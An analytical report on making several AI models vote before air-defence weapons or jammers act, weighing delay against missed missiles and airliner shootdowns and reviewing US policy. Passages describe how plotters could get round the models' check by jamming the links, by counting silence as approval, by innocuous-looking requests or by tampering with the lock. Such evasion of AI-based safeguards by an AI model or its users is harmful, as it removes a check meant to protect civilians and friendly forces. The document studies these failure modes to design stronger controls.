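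A two-of-three quorum avoids this problem but weakens the check. If two models share the weapon's radar and the third uses distant data, a false radar track could lead the first two to approve a shot, and the weapon would fire even if the third rejected it.

People's judgments can lose their independence in the same way. Newdick recalls that in 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, although they had looked at the aircraft first. The lead pilot had announced that the helicopters were Iraqi, and when the second pilot reported seeing two helicopters, the lead pilot took this as confirmation. A model that receives another model's conclusion along with the data could easily make the same kind of mistake, so each model should give its answer before it receives the others'.

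### What a refused or late shot could cost

The Vincennes crew had good reason to fear waiting too long. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, also in the Persian Gulf. The Stark did not fire in its own defence, and 37 sailors died.

A small chance of refusal in each engagement adds up over several missiles. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and probably destroyed all of them, and none caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. If each engagement had required a unanimous vote with the accuracy in the worked example, the chance of holding fire against at least one missile would have been 1 − 0.941⁹, or about 42 percent, at a time when commanders feared chemical warheads. With the two-of-three quorum, that chance would have been about 1 percent.

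Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. If 200 of those attacks had each required one vote, the models would have refused about 12 shots at real threats under a unanimity rule and probably none under the quorum. A destroyer has a crew of around 300, so one hit could kill far more people than the loss of a fighter. Other ships and close-in guns might have stopped some of the missiles, and the models could have voted again as better data arrived, so a refusal might only have delayed the shot.

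A short delay can let more missiles through than wrong votes do if it leaves no time for a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, one shot lets 30 percent of missiles through, and two shots in succession let 9 percent through. Against the faster sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, a few seconds of voting before each shot would leave no time for the second shot. That would let through 21 more missiles per hundred, compared with about six more from wrong refusals when the models must agree unanimously.

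False engagements can be just as deadly. The shootdowns in 1988, 2003, 2020 and 2024 killed 469 people, all but three of them on two airliners. Airliners are among the easiest aircraft to check, since they follow published routes and broadcast their identity. One voter could compare each track with civil air-traffic data in far less time than a reasoning model needs. An enemy could make a missile or drone broadcast an airliner's identity, so the voter would also have to check that the object was flying like an airliner.

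Past shootdowns can't show how well requiring agreement would work, because a model that always refused to fire would have prevented all of them but also let every missile through. A fair test would replay recordings of real attacks and of friendly aircraft, with the same broken equipment and deadlines, and count both the attacks missed and the friendly aircraft fired on. No military has published such a test.

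## Drone swarms and electronic warfare

Drones strain a vote by their numbers, and electronic warfare strains it by its speed.

A defence has minutes to respond to a single propeller drone, but drones often arrive together. Suppose 60 come within range of a base over 90 seconds, one every 1.5 seconds, and three AI models take three seconds to vote on each. If the models judge one drone at a time, they will have voted on only 30 after 90 seconds, and the base will wait another 90 seconds for permission to fire at the last one.

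A queue can grow long even when the models are fast enough on average, because drones do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a vote begins is

*W* = *ρs*/(2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *s* is the length of a vote and *ρ* is the share of the time that the models are busy. With a drone every 1.5 seconds on average, a one-second vote keeps the models busy two-thirds of the time, and each drone waits about one second for its turn. A 1.4-second vote keeps them busy 93 percent of the time, and the wait rises to 9.8 seconds. The formula describes a long raid, and a short one may end before the queue has built up. Still, slightly slower models can cost a defence far more time in a mass attack than they would against one drone.

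### What more computers can fix

Running several sets of the three models in parallel can remove this queue. Two sets would keep up with evenly spaced drones, and four or five would have spare capacity for clusters. If all 60 drones appeared at once, six sets would need 30 seconds to vote on them. Each set needs its own processors, because models that share a processor can slow down sharply.

The other limits on the defence would remain. The table's success rate for interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, is close to the official figure of over 60 percent of missions, published by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The other numbers in the table are invented.

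| What the base has | Assumption | Drones it can deal with in 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One set of models | 3 s per vote | 30 |
| Two sets of models | 3 s per vote | 60 |
| One gun | 5 s per drone | 18 |
| 40 interceptor drones | 60% succeed | 24 |
| One operator who approves every shot | 10 s per drone | 9 |

If the base has only one gun, the vote has little effect, because the models can vote on the next drone while the gun fires at the current one. The vote therefore delays only the first shot, and the gun engages 17 drones instead of 18.

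Faster computers do not keep interceptors from running out. At a 60 percent success rate, destroying 60 drones takes about 100 interceptors on average. Missiles are more reliable but much scarcer, and Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported in August that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had drained stocks. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* points out that even if 95 percent hit, 1,000 missiles a month may not be enough against an enemy who sends 5,000 drones.

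The operator is the tightest limit in the example. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes mass drone attacks as a contest between the number of drones and the number of targets a person can process each minute. An operator could approve all 60 shots with one press, but would then have checked none of them properly. The models' votes would be the only check on each target, so a mass attack makes concurrence both more valuable and harder to carry out.

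### Counter-drone defences in Ukraine

Ukraine faces these attacks every night. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counted 2,500 Russian drones in one week of May. Most are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, or decoys flown with them. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia has accepted losing more than 75 percent of its drones in order to wear down the defences.

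Interceptor drones have become one of Ukraine's main defenses against Shahed drones, largely because of their price. An interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, compared with as little as $35,000 for a Shahed and over $3 million for a Patriot missile, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). In February 2026, interceptors brought down more than 70 percent of the Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed over Kyiv.

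Pilots fly most of these interceptors by hand. In dev.ua's *Nobody understands what a jet interceptor is*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says the pilot watches through the interceptor's camera, catches up with the Shahed and attacks it from behind. The pilot may be hundreds of kilometres away, according to The Insider.

Newer interceptors automate more of the flight. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) reports that Octopus, which Ukraine developed with Britain, recognises its target in camera images and steers itself during the final approach. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that has been tested in combat near Kharkiv and automates 95 percent of the interception, from launch to impact. The ministry does not explain how it calculated that figure. An operator still selects the target and gives the command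 to engage, and a concurrence rule would govern these decisions. The AI models would therefore vote after the operator chooses a target and before launch, and the automation that follows would not interfere with the vote.

Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds in October and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. The defences stopped 89 percent of the propeller-driven drones but only 66 percent of the newer jet-powered ones. In a week in late November, the figures were 91 and 77 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By 6 December, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure for jets at 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

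These wartime figures come from one side and combine every kind of defence. Beskrestnov estimated in the summer that missiles accounted for about 80 percent of the jets shot down. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how well autonomous interceptors work.

### The Gulf and the United States

The Gulf states have reported higher success rates than Ukraine's against jets, though mostly with more expensive weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates detected 209 drones and intercepted 195 of them, while also dealing with 137 ballistic missiles (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). In March, the Emirati newspaper Aletihad published a later official count of 1,475 drones. The defences had intercepted 1,385 of them, or 94 percent, and the other 90 fell on the country's territory. By June, the Gulf states together had intercepted over 7,000 missiles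 and drones (Gulf Times, 2026, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*).

The most serious delay in the Gulf may be political. Alotaibi (2026), in *The Gulf Arab States Need a Shield Built for Limited Trust*, complains that the shared defence "still too often waits for national permission to act". A vote among models could lengthen this wait if each state insisted on its own model and veto, or shorten it if governments trusted their models to give the permission that officials now give by telephone.

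The US Army's Coyote interceptor costs about $100,000 and follows radar tracks sent by its launch truck. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* says that the Coyote was regularly hitting targets in tests by 2020. In Syria three years later, Coyotes shot down several drones in one attack, but another drone got through and injured several allied Kurdish fighters. Supervised weapons that defend a base against a mass attack are exempt from senior review, as Phalanx is, so commanders can choose whether a person approves each shot or only watches.

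The American-designed Merops interceptor has been used in Ukraine, but Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one human pilot. Steckler attributes this mainly to the machines' limited perception and computing power. The best object detectors that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models run far too slowly on a drone's computer for use in battle.

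### Why interceptors miss

For most interceptors, finding and catching the target is harder than deciding to attack it. A Ukrainian squadron commander with the call sign Ramzes said in Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026) that an interceptor should be at least 25 percent faster than its target. An interceptor flying at 310 km/h behind a drone flying at 300 km/h will run out of battery before reaching it. Crews also need to see the target in most engagements, and Ramzes said almost all Shaheds can get through when they fly inside clouds.

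Attacking head-on avoids the chase but makes steering harder. Marc Lange, who tests interceptors, gives the example of a jet drone at 400 km/h and an interceptor at 250 km/h, which approach each other at 650 km/h. He compares the task to piloting a shoebox into half a square metre. At that speed, the two aircraft get six metres closer between pictures from a camera that takes 30 a second. Writing as techwars (2026), Lange also claims that most demonstrations of interceptor drones end with few hits or none because the sensors and control software are unreliable. He gives no figures, but the claim fits the number of human pilots that Ukraine still employs.

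Some people disagree that decision time is secondary. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), Colonel Oleksandr Saienko warns that against a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h, "even a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible". Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, tells the same outlet that guidance, tracking and the final approach reach their technical limits at jet speeds. Decision time may still be secondary if the models vote quickly. A drone at 600 km/h covers five kilometres in 30 seconds, but only about 170 metres in the one second that a fast vote might take.

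A short delay does matter in a chase. If the drone flies at speed *v* and the interceptor follows at speed *u*, each second of delay before launch adds *v*/(*u* − *v*) seconds to the pursuit:

- An interceptor at 300 km/h behind a propeller drone at 185 km/h needs 1.6 extra seconds.
- One at 375 km/h behind a jet at 300 km/h needs four.
- One at 310 km/h behind the same jet needs 30.

In the last case, a three-second vote would add a minute and a half of flying, which could easily exhaust the battery. A faster interceptor, or one that waits ahead of the drone, would help much more than a faster vote.

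Gun crews are also short of time, with only seconds to detect, identify, aim at and fire on a drone flying at 400 to 450 km/h (LB.ua, 2025). Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a crew near Kyiv that saw a jet drone appear on its tablet and fly past moments later, too high for its machine guns to reach. Earlier detection would help such crews, but Ukraine's radar coverage is "far from complete", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. One type of ground radar can track targets at 10 to 35 km, depending on the target, according to the same article. A jet drone at 500 km/h covers 10 km in 72 seconds and 35 km in just over four minutes.

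Poor sensing would also delay a vote. If one of three models needs a camera image and the drone is in cloud, that model cannot properly approve the shot, and a unanimous rule would block it. Radar alone might not distinguish a Shahed from a friendly drone of similar size. The defence would then have to wait for a clear view, however fast the models were.

Crews under attack may also refuse to wait for approval to fire. Russian operators have begun to steer some Shaheds by live video and have struck air-defence positions with them. In Euromaidan Press' *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders*, Beskrestnov, known as Flash, tells crews not to wait for orders but also warns them not to give away their position by firing carelessly. Crews that won't wait for a commander probably won't wait for a slow model.

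### How a jammer chooses its response

One jamming transmitter can disrupt many drones at once and needs only one approval to do it. CSIS reports that Ukraine has relied increasingly on electronic warfare to make drones miss when there are too many to shoot down. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's official reveals how Russia learned to jam interceptor drones* (2026), Beskrestnov says he suspects that some Russian Shaheds carry one jammer against interceptors and another against radars. If so, those jammers could also cut the radio links between the models and the weapon.

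A jammer that protects an aircraft from radar works through a loop:

1. **Sense.** A receiver picks up radar pulses and measures their frequency, length, spacing and direction.
2. **Sort.** Software separates the pulses of one radar from those of all the others.
3. **Classify.** It compares the pattern with a library of known radars.
4. **Choose.** The library lists a response, such as noise that drowns the echo or a false echo that puts the aircraft in the wrong place.
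5. **Transmit.**
6. **Assess.** The receiver listens for changes in the radar's behaviour, and the loop starts again.

Existing electronic warfare systems adapt slowly because they depend on a library of known threats, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). Many modern radars can change their signals through software, and militaries keep some modes secret until a war starts, which Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the capabilities of cognitive radar & EW systems* describes as a challenge to any fixed library. Traditionally, an aircraft that met an unfamiliar signal had to record it and take it home, where engineers would work out a response for later missions. Cheap equipment makes the problem worse. An official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2022 that anyone could build a jammer for a few thousand dollars (Isby, 2022,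 *Software-defined technology is 'democratising' electronic warfare, says DARPA official*).

DARPA therefore started a programme called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, which aims to generate responses to unknown radars during the mission. BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* lists the steps as characterising the new radar, synthesising a countermeasure and assessing whether it worked. A related DARPA programme, BLADE, also uses learning in the field. AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes the aim of doing all this "in real time".

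The term "real time" doesn't specify a speed, and precise figures are scarce. According to a glossary entry on the trade website RF Essentials, a learning system completes the whole loop in less than a millisecond, while reprogramming a jammer by hand takes minutes. This is weak evidence of what any fielded jammer achieves, but the radar's timing suggests a similar scale.

### Why the models cannot vote on each pulse

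A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second leaves one millisecond between them. The fastest vote described earlier, among small image detectors, takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, so 10 to 20 more pulses would arrive before the models agreed on the first.

Adding processors would let the models keep up with the pulses, but it would not shorten the delay. Ten radars that each send 1,000 pulses a second produce 10,000 pulses a second in total. A model that takes 14 milliseconds per pulse would need 140 processors to keep up, and three models would need 420. Although a drone can wait in a queue for a few seconds, a pulse has to be handled immediately, and each answer would still come 14 milliseconds late.

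False echoes need the most precise timing. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return, so each microsecond of delay makes the false aircraft appear 150 metres farther away. A 20-millisecond delay adds 3,000 km. Delay also hampers jamming of frequency-hopping radios. A radio that changes channel 100 times a second spends 10 milliseconds on each, so it will have left a channel by the time the models have approved jamming it.

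Some jamming is much less urgent. A transmitter that fills a drone's control frequencies with noise does not have to match individual pulses, and a propeller drone travels only about 100 metres during a two-second vote. The models could therefore vote on whether to start jamming, but not on each transmission that follows.

### What the models could vote on instead

Models could agree in advance on which signals a jammer may respond to by itself, in which frequency bands, over what area and for how long. For instance, three models might permit an aircraft to jam any of 40 listed radars between 8 and 10 GHz, within 100 km of a given point, for the next 30 minutes. The jammer could then respond at full speed within those limits.

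Having several models vote on changes to the signal library would guard against mistakes and sabotage. A saboteur might add an allied radar or a police radio network to the list of threats. Models from different developers could check each new entry before the mission, when a delay of a few minutes hardly matters. During the mission, a large reasoning model might take ten seconds to check an urgent addition, and an aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km in that time. The delay could be dangerous close to an enemy missile battery, but it is still much shorter than reprogramming by hand would take.

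A jammer that learns in the field is harder to approve because it may generate a response that nobody has listed in advance. The models could not assess each new response in time, but they could still set limits on the jammer's frequency bands, power, area and duration, which would apply to any waveform the software generates.

Fairly simple equipment can enforce some of these limits. A filter can block transmission outside the approved band, and a timer can cut the power. An area limit is harder to enforce because it depends on the jammer's position, and satellite navigation may fail during electronic warfare. The jammer would need another way to find its position, or would have to stop transmitting when its position became uncertain. Its signal will also cross the boundary of any approved area, so the models would have to assess where the signal goes as well as where the jammer is.

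### When jamming does lasting harm

Jamming is usually easier to undo than firing. A friendly radio jammed by mistake normally works again once the jamming stops, but a missile strike on a friendly aircraft cannot be reversed. This is a good reason to accept a less thorough check for a few seconds of jamming in self-defence, particularly when not jamming might let a missile reach a ship.

However, irreversible harm may occur while the signal is gone. In December 2024, the crew of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 reported losing GPS as they approached Grozny, in Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. They tried and failed to land in poor visibility. Russian air-defence missiles then damaged the aircraft, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. The loss of GPS made a difficult approach harder and may have kept the airliner near the fighting for longer.

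Interference can reach far because GPS signals are very weak when they arrive. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a 10-watt jammer 100 km away can be more than 1,000 times as strong at the receiver as the satellite's. The horizon formula used earlier for ships gives an airliner at 10,000 metres a line of sight to the ground of about 410 km. A jammer meant to protect one base could therefore affect flights over a neighbouring country. Pilots have other ways to navigate, so most flights would arrive safely, but if the models' assessment covered only the base, it would omit the risk to those flights.

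Jamming can also cause false engagements by other weapons. The Link 16 network, IFF and airliners' identification signals all use frequencies between 960 and 1,215 MHz. A jammer covering this band could prevent a nearby missile battery from identifying friendly aircraft and cut off the models that might have recognised them. Three models could then agree to fire because jamming approved in a separate vote had removed the evidence against the shot. Whoever approves jamming in this band should know which weapons depend on it.

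Emergency services are vulnerable to jamming because minutes matter to them. An ambulance crew that misses a call about a heart attack cannot make up for it when the radio comes back. Someone plotting a coup might want this disruption, since jamming phones and police radios in a capital would make it harder to organise resistance. Such an operation would take hours to prepare and would probably have to last for hours, so even the slowest models would have time to assess it before the first transmission.

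## Ways to keep the requirement without delaying the shot

AI models that must agree before a weapon fires can do some of their work outside the time between detection and launch, by voting before the target appears or while the interceptor is in flight. The rule can also exempt weapons that must fire too soon for a vote. Five designs use these options, and each weakens the check in some way.

Suppose the ship from the earlier calculations is guarding a strait where it expects sea-skimming missiles at 900 m/s. Airliners climb out of a nearby airport, and a helicopter flying at 70 m/s carries workers to gas platforms. The crew still have 19 seconds to decide. The ship's three models take ten seconds to reason about each target and must be unanimous, so a vote before every shot would leave no time for a second shot.

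### Approving the limits in advance

Under pre-approval, the models vote in advance on a set of limits, and a lock on the launcher checks each track against them. The captain might ask for six hours' permission to fire, within a marked part of the strait, at anything flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 400 m/s. The models can spend ten minutes on this request. When a missile appears, the lock only has to compare a few numbers, so the crew keep all 19 seconds.

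These limits protect civilian traffic well because the helicopter and the airliners are much too slow to meet them. A missile at 300 m/s would also be too slow, but it leaves about 72 seconds, enough for an ordinary vote. If the captain lowered the minimum speed to 250 m/s to cover both missiles, a Navy jet returning fast and low could meet it. Aegis doctrine statements already contain criteria like these. The crew can rewrite those criteria, but changing a pre-approved limit would take a new vote.

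Pre-approval does not help when the track is wrong, because a false track, like the one that led to the loss of a Navy jet in 2003, can meet any speed limit set in advance.

A permit can also outlast the reasons for it. If a ceasefire begins at a random moment during a permit, the permit stays in force for half its length on average, or three hours for a six-hour permit. Thirty-minute permits would cut this to 15 minutes and require 48 votes a day, which is little work for the models. However, short permits lapse quickly when the link to the models fails, as USS Gettysburg's data network did for about three hours on the night the ship fired at American jets. A ship could carry its own models, but one crew would then have physical access to all of them.

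Pre-approval has an advantage over voting on each shot in preventing a coup, because the models review a whole plan and have time to check who ordered it. A request to control the air over the capital for a weekend is much more obviously unusual than a single radar track. A careful plotter would request something more ordinary, such as permission to shoot at low, slow aircraft near the president's residence because of a drone threat, and then use it against a minister's helicopter. The models should therefore flag a low minimum target speed in a request as a warning sign.

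American policy already requires such limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, usually known as Directive 3000.09) requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or seek its operator's input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was added in 2023. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place.

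### One vote to enter automatic mode

The models could vote once per attack, instead of once per target, on whether the situation justifies automatic mode. If they agree, the system may engage anything that meets the crew's criteria without another vote.

| Missile | Wait if the models vote on every shot | Wait if they vote once, starting when the first missile appears |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 s | 10 s |
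| Second | 15 s | 5 s |
| Third | 20 s | None |
| Fourth | 25 s | None |

With a vote on every shot, the third and fourth missiles wait longer than the 19 seconds available. A second set of models would limit every wait to ten seconds, but the single vote would be faster from the second missile on. The single vote would cause no delay if the models finished before the first missile appeared, as they might have done in the Red Sea when a surveillance drone gave crews several minutes' warning.

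This vote does little to protect the helicopter. The models have agreed that the ship is under attack, which may be true, but their vote does not cover the helicopter. The Houthis had attacked the Gettysburg's strike group on the night of the shootdown, so models voting only on the overall situation would probably have approved automatic mode.

Entering automatic mode is dangerous because any track that already meets the criteria immediately becomes a target. That is why the Patriot battery fired at the Navy jet. So before the models vote, they should receive a list of the tracks the system would fire at as soon as the mode came on. Leaving automatic mode should be easier than entering it, so any one model or officer on watch should be able to end it.

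This design restrains a plotter only if the plotter needs automatic mode. A crew involved in the plot could approve each shot by hand in semi-automatic mode, without the models' agreement.

### Launching first and voting during the flight

The ship can launch the interceptor at once and have the models vote while it is flying. The interceptor destroys itself or turns away unless it receives their approval. This relaxes the original rule by requiring agreement before impact instead of before launch.

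The models have

(*R* − *vt*)/(*u* + *v*) − *s*

seconds to vote. As before, *R* is the detection range, *v* the target's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *t* the time from detection to launch. The new term *s* is a margin for sending the command and steering clear of the target. If the ship launches after five seconds and the margin is two seconds, the models have 9.8 seconds to vote on the fast missile and about 18 on the slow one. If the ship mistook the helicopter for a missile and fired at it from 20 km, they would have nearly 19 seconds to save it.

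Models that take ten seconds are too slow for the fast missile, while large models that answer directly in one or two seconds would have time to spare. But the available time shrinks as the target gets closer. An interceptor reaches a target 2 km away in 2.2 seconds, which leaves almost no time for a vote, and nobody can recall a bullet from a close-in gun.

Patriot crews can already stop an engagement this way. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as operator-supervised if an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

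Every aborted shot wastes an interceptor, and crews may launch more readily if they expect the models to correct their mistakes. An enemy pilot who sees a missile coming will also probably treat it as an attack, even if it later turns away. The crew of one of the Gettysburg's targets ejected before the missile hit, so an abort in the last seconds would have saved neither lives nor the jet. During a coup, a few launches might be enough to keep government aircraft on the ground.

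The radio link to the interceptor is another weak point. If the interceptor needs approval to continue, an enemy can protect every missile in the attack by jamming the link. A plotter can exploit the opposite design, in which the interceptor continues unless the models refuse, by jamming the link so that a refusal never arrives.

### A deadline and a default

A deadline limits the delay that a slow or broken model can cause, but somebody has to decide beforehand how to count a missing vote. If it counts as a refusal and the vote must be unanimous, an attacker can stop the ship from firing by cutting off one model. If it counts as an approval, a plotter can cut off all three models and fire without their agreement.

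Treating silence as approval is risky even without a plotter. In the timing tests described earlier, 45 percent of one reasoning model's answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. If three models each had that chance of answering in time, independently of one another, all three would miss the deadline 17 percent of the time, and the weapon would fire without any check. This would probably happen most often with ambiguous targets.

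A fixed deadline is unnecessary, because most objects leave much more time than a fast missile does. The table gives the latest moment to launch at an object flying straight towards the ship from 25.7 km, if one shot is enough.

| Object | Speed | Latest launch after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 900 m/s | 24 s |
| Slow missile | 300 m/s | 77 s |
| Fighter | 250 m/s | 93 s |
| Climbing airliner | 150 m/s | 2 min 36 s |
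| Helicopter | 70 m/s | 5 min 36 s |

Everything except the fast missile leaves the crew over a minute to decide. If a model has not answered by then, it has probably failed, and the crew have had time to examine the target themselves. The ship could therefore fire at objects faster than 400 m/s if a model does not answer, and hold fire for anything slower.

A rough calculation supports different defaults. Suppose a false engagement would kill *F* people, a leaker would kill *K*, and the track has a probability *q* of being a real threat. If every shot hits, firing costs fewer lives on average when

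*q* > *F*/(*F* + *K*).

If firing by mistake would kill 290 people, as on Iran Air Flight 655, and failing to stop a missile would kill 37, as on USS Stark, the crew should fire only if they are at least 89 percent sure the object is a missile. If the missile would kill a crew of 300, the threshold falls to 49 percent. An object flying at 900 m/s just above the water meets both thresholds, as long as the track is real. An unidentified object flying at 150 m/s near an airport may fall below both.

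The Pentagon once required a similar default for some drones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous armed drones to be designed so that they would not choose new targets on their own if they lost contact with their operators. The matching paragraph of the 2023 directive omits this requirement.

### Leaving out the fastest weapons

The last design exempts some weapons from voting. On the example ship, the obvious candidate is the close-in gun, which has about two seconds to stop the fast missile once the missile is in range. The longer-range interceptors would still need a vote.

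The risk to other aircraft depends heavily on the weapon's range. A gun with a range of one nautical mile threatens an area of about 11 square kilometres, while an interceptor with a range of 50 km threatens more than 700 times that area. If the helicopter's route stays 5 km from the ship, the helicopter is out of range of an exempt gun but not of an exempt interceptor.

Accidents can still happen at short range. In 1996, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

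Even the gun may not need a complete exemption. A vote among small image detectors takes about 20 milliseconds, roughly the time the gun takes to fire one or two rounds. If the ship has a suitable camera, the detectors could block fire at a helicopter or an airliner and otherwise let the gun fire. The gun would then be exempt only from needing the agreement of the slower models that can judge an order.

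### The exemption in American policy

Directive 3000.09 contains the best-known exemption for fast defences. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A weapon can skip this review if an operator supervises it, it attacks equipment rather than people, and it defends crewed installations, vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack tries to overwhelm a defence with numbers. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approval process for new equipment.

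The senior review takes place long before any battle, so skipping it saves no time when a missile appears. The short time available in an engagement can therefore explain why a weapon needs an automatic mode, but not why it should be exempt from review. Decades of experience with systems such as Aegis and Patriot might better justify the exemption, but not for a new weapon that uses trained models. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that an exception for these defences may be legitimate, though it criticises the directive as a whole.

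The exemption became broader in 2023. The 2012 version covered defences on board a crewed vehicle or ship and static defence of a crewed installation. Scharre explains that under that version people were close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also allows networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from what it defends. It adds supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, which Scharre notes need not be facing a time-critical or saturation attack.

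The directive also lets one of the reviewing officials ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review for any autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need". A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

Outsiders cannot tell how much effect the review or the exemption has. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, and an official who declined in 2023 to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

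The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one published.

A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Congress may settle some of this itself. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee's draft would write the existing review process into law and create a record of failures and near misses, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. If the Senate's draft passed, the exemption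 could become law along with the review.

### Five seconds for a person

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified.

The five-second figure comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a basic understanding of the traffic around them. Their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* chooses five seconds, between the two, as a minimum that commanders could raise where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

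This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because a driver looks at a road while an air-defence operator has to interpret symbols on a screen. To argue against a much longer wait, ARI cites a study in which people were worse at identifying friendly forces when position reports were about ten seconds old. Those errors came from old data, so an operator who spends ten seconds thinking while the screen keeps updating would not necessarily make them.

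ARI also cites the 2003 Tornado shootdown, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. If the crew had about a minute, as the British inquiry found, a five-second minimum would have made no difference. ARI acknowledges that the case does not prove five seconds would have been enough.

The proposal concerns people, and nothing in the research about drivers applies to AI models. But if an operator has to wait five seconds anyway, large models that answer in one or two seconds could vote during the wait without adding delay.

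ARI would exclude systems that stop incoming munitions, such as the active protection systems on tanks and the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. The minimum would apply by default to decisions to attack people or "platforms", a term that includes crewed aircraft and ships.

This distinction is sensible, but it depends on correct identification. Patriot's software labelled both of the friendly jets it shot down in 2003 as missiles, and the Gettysburg made the same mistake about its first target. An exemption based on such labels would have applied to all three crewed aircraft. It would be safer to base the exemption on measurements that an aircraft cannot match, such as a speed of 900 m/s at a height of 5 metres, and to have a second sensor confirm them.

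### What exempt weapons could do in a coup

A plotter who controls air defences and jammers can decide who flies and who communicates. Exempting these systems completely from the requirement would therefore be risky, even though they have the least time to spare and seem the least useful to a plotter because they cannot be used to arrest ministers or occupy a parliament.

In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, mutinied under its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its fighters took over the military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and sent an armed column with mobile air-defence systems towards Moscow. Wagner forces shot down an Il-22M command aircraft and several Russian helicopters, some of which reportedly carried jamming equipment. More than ten airmen were reported killed.

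Aircraft were among the government's quickest ways to stop the column, but Wagner's air defences made using them dangerous. The column halted about 200 km from Moscow after Prigozhin accepted a deal, and most of the army had not joined him. The episode is evidence that air defences can protect a march on a capital, though they cannot take the capital themselves.

These engagements were not especially urgent, since a helicopter at 70 m/s flies only 700 metres during a ten-second vote. If Wagner's weapons had been exempt from the vote only for targets faster than 400 m/s, the models would have had to approve every shot at the helicopters and the Il-22M. They might have refused, since the targets were Russian military aircraft over Russia. But the fighters had the weapons and could have tried to remove the lock. Directive 3000.09 already requires anti-tamper mechanisms, and here they would have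 to resist tampering by the weapon's own crew.

Automatic refusal to fire on a country's own aircraft would create a different problem during a coup, when a government needs to shoot at its own air force's jets. In the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, rebel pilots flew F-16s over Ankara and bombed the parliament. The models would have to determine which side was acting lawfully, and they could easily get it wrong while both sides were giving orders. A coup takes hours, so there would at least be time for the models to assess this.

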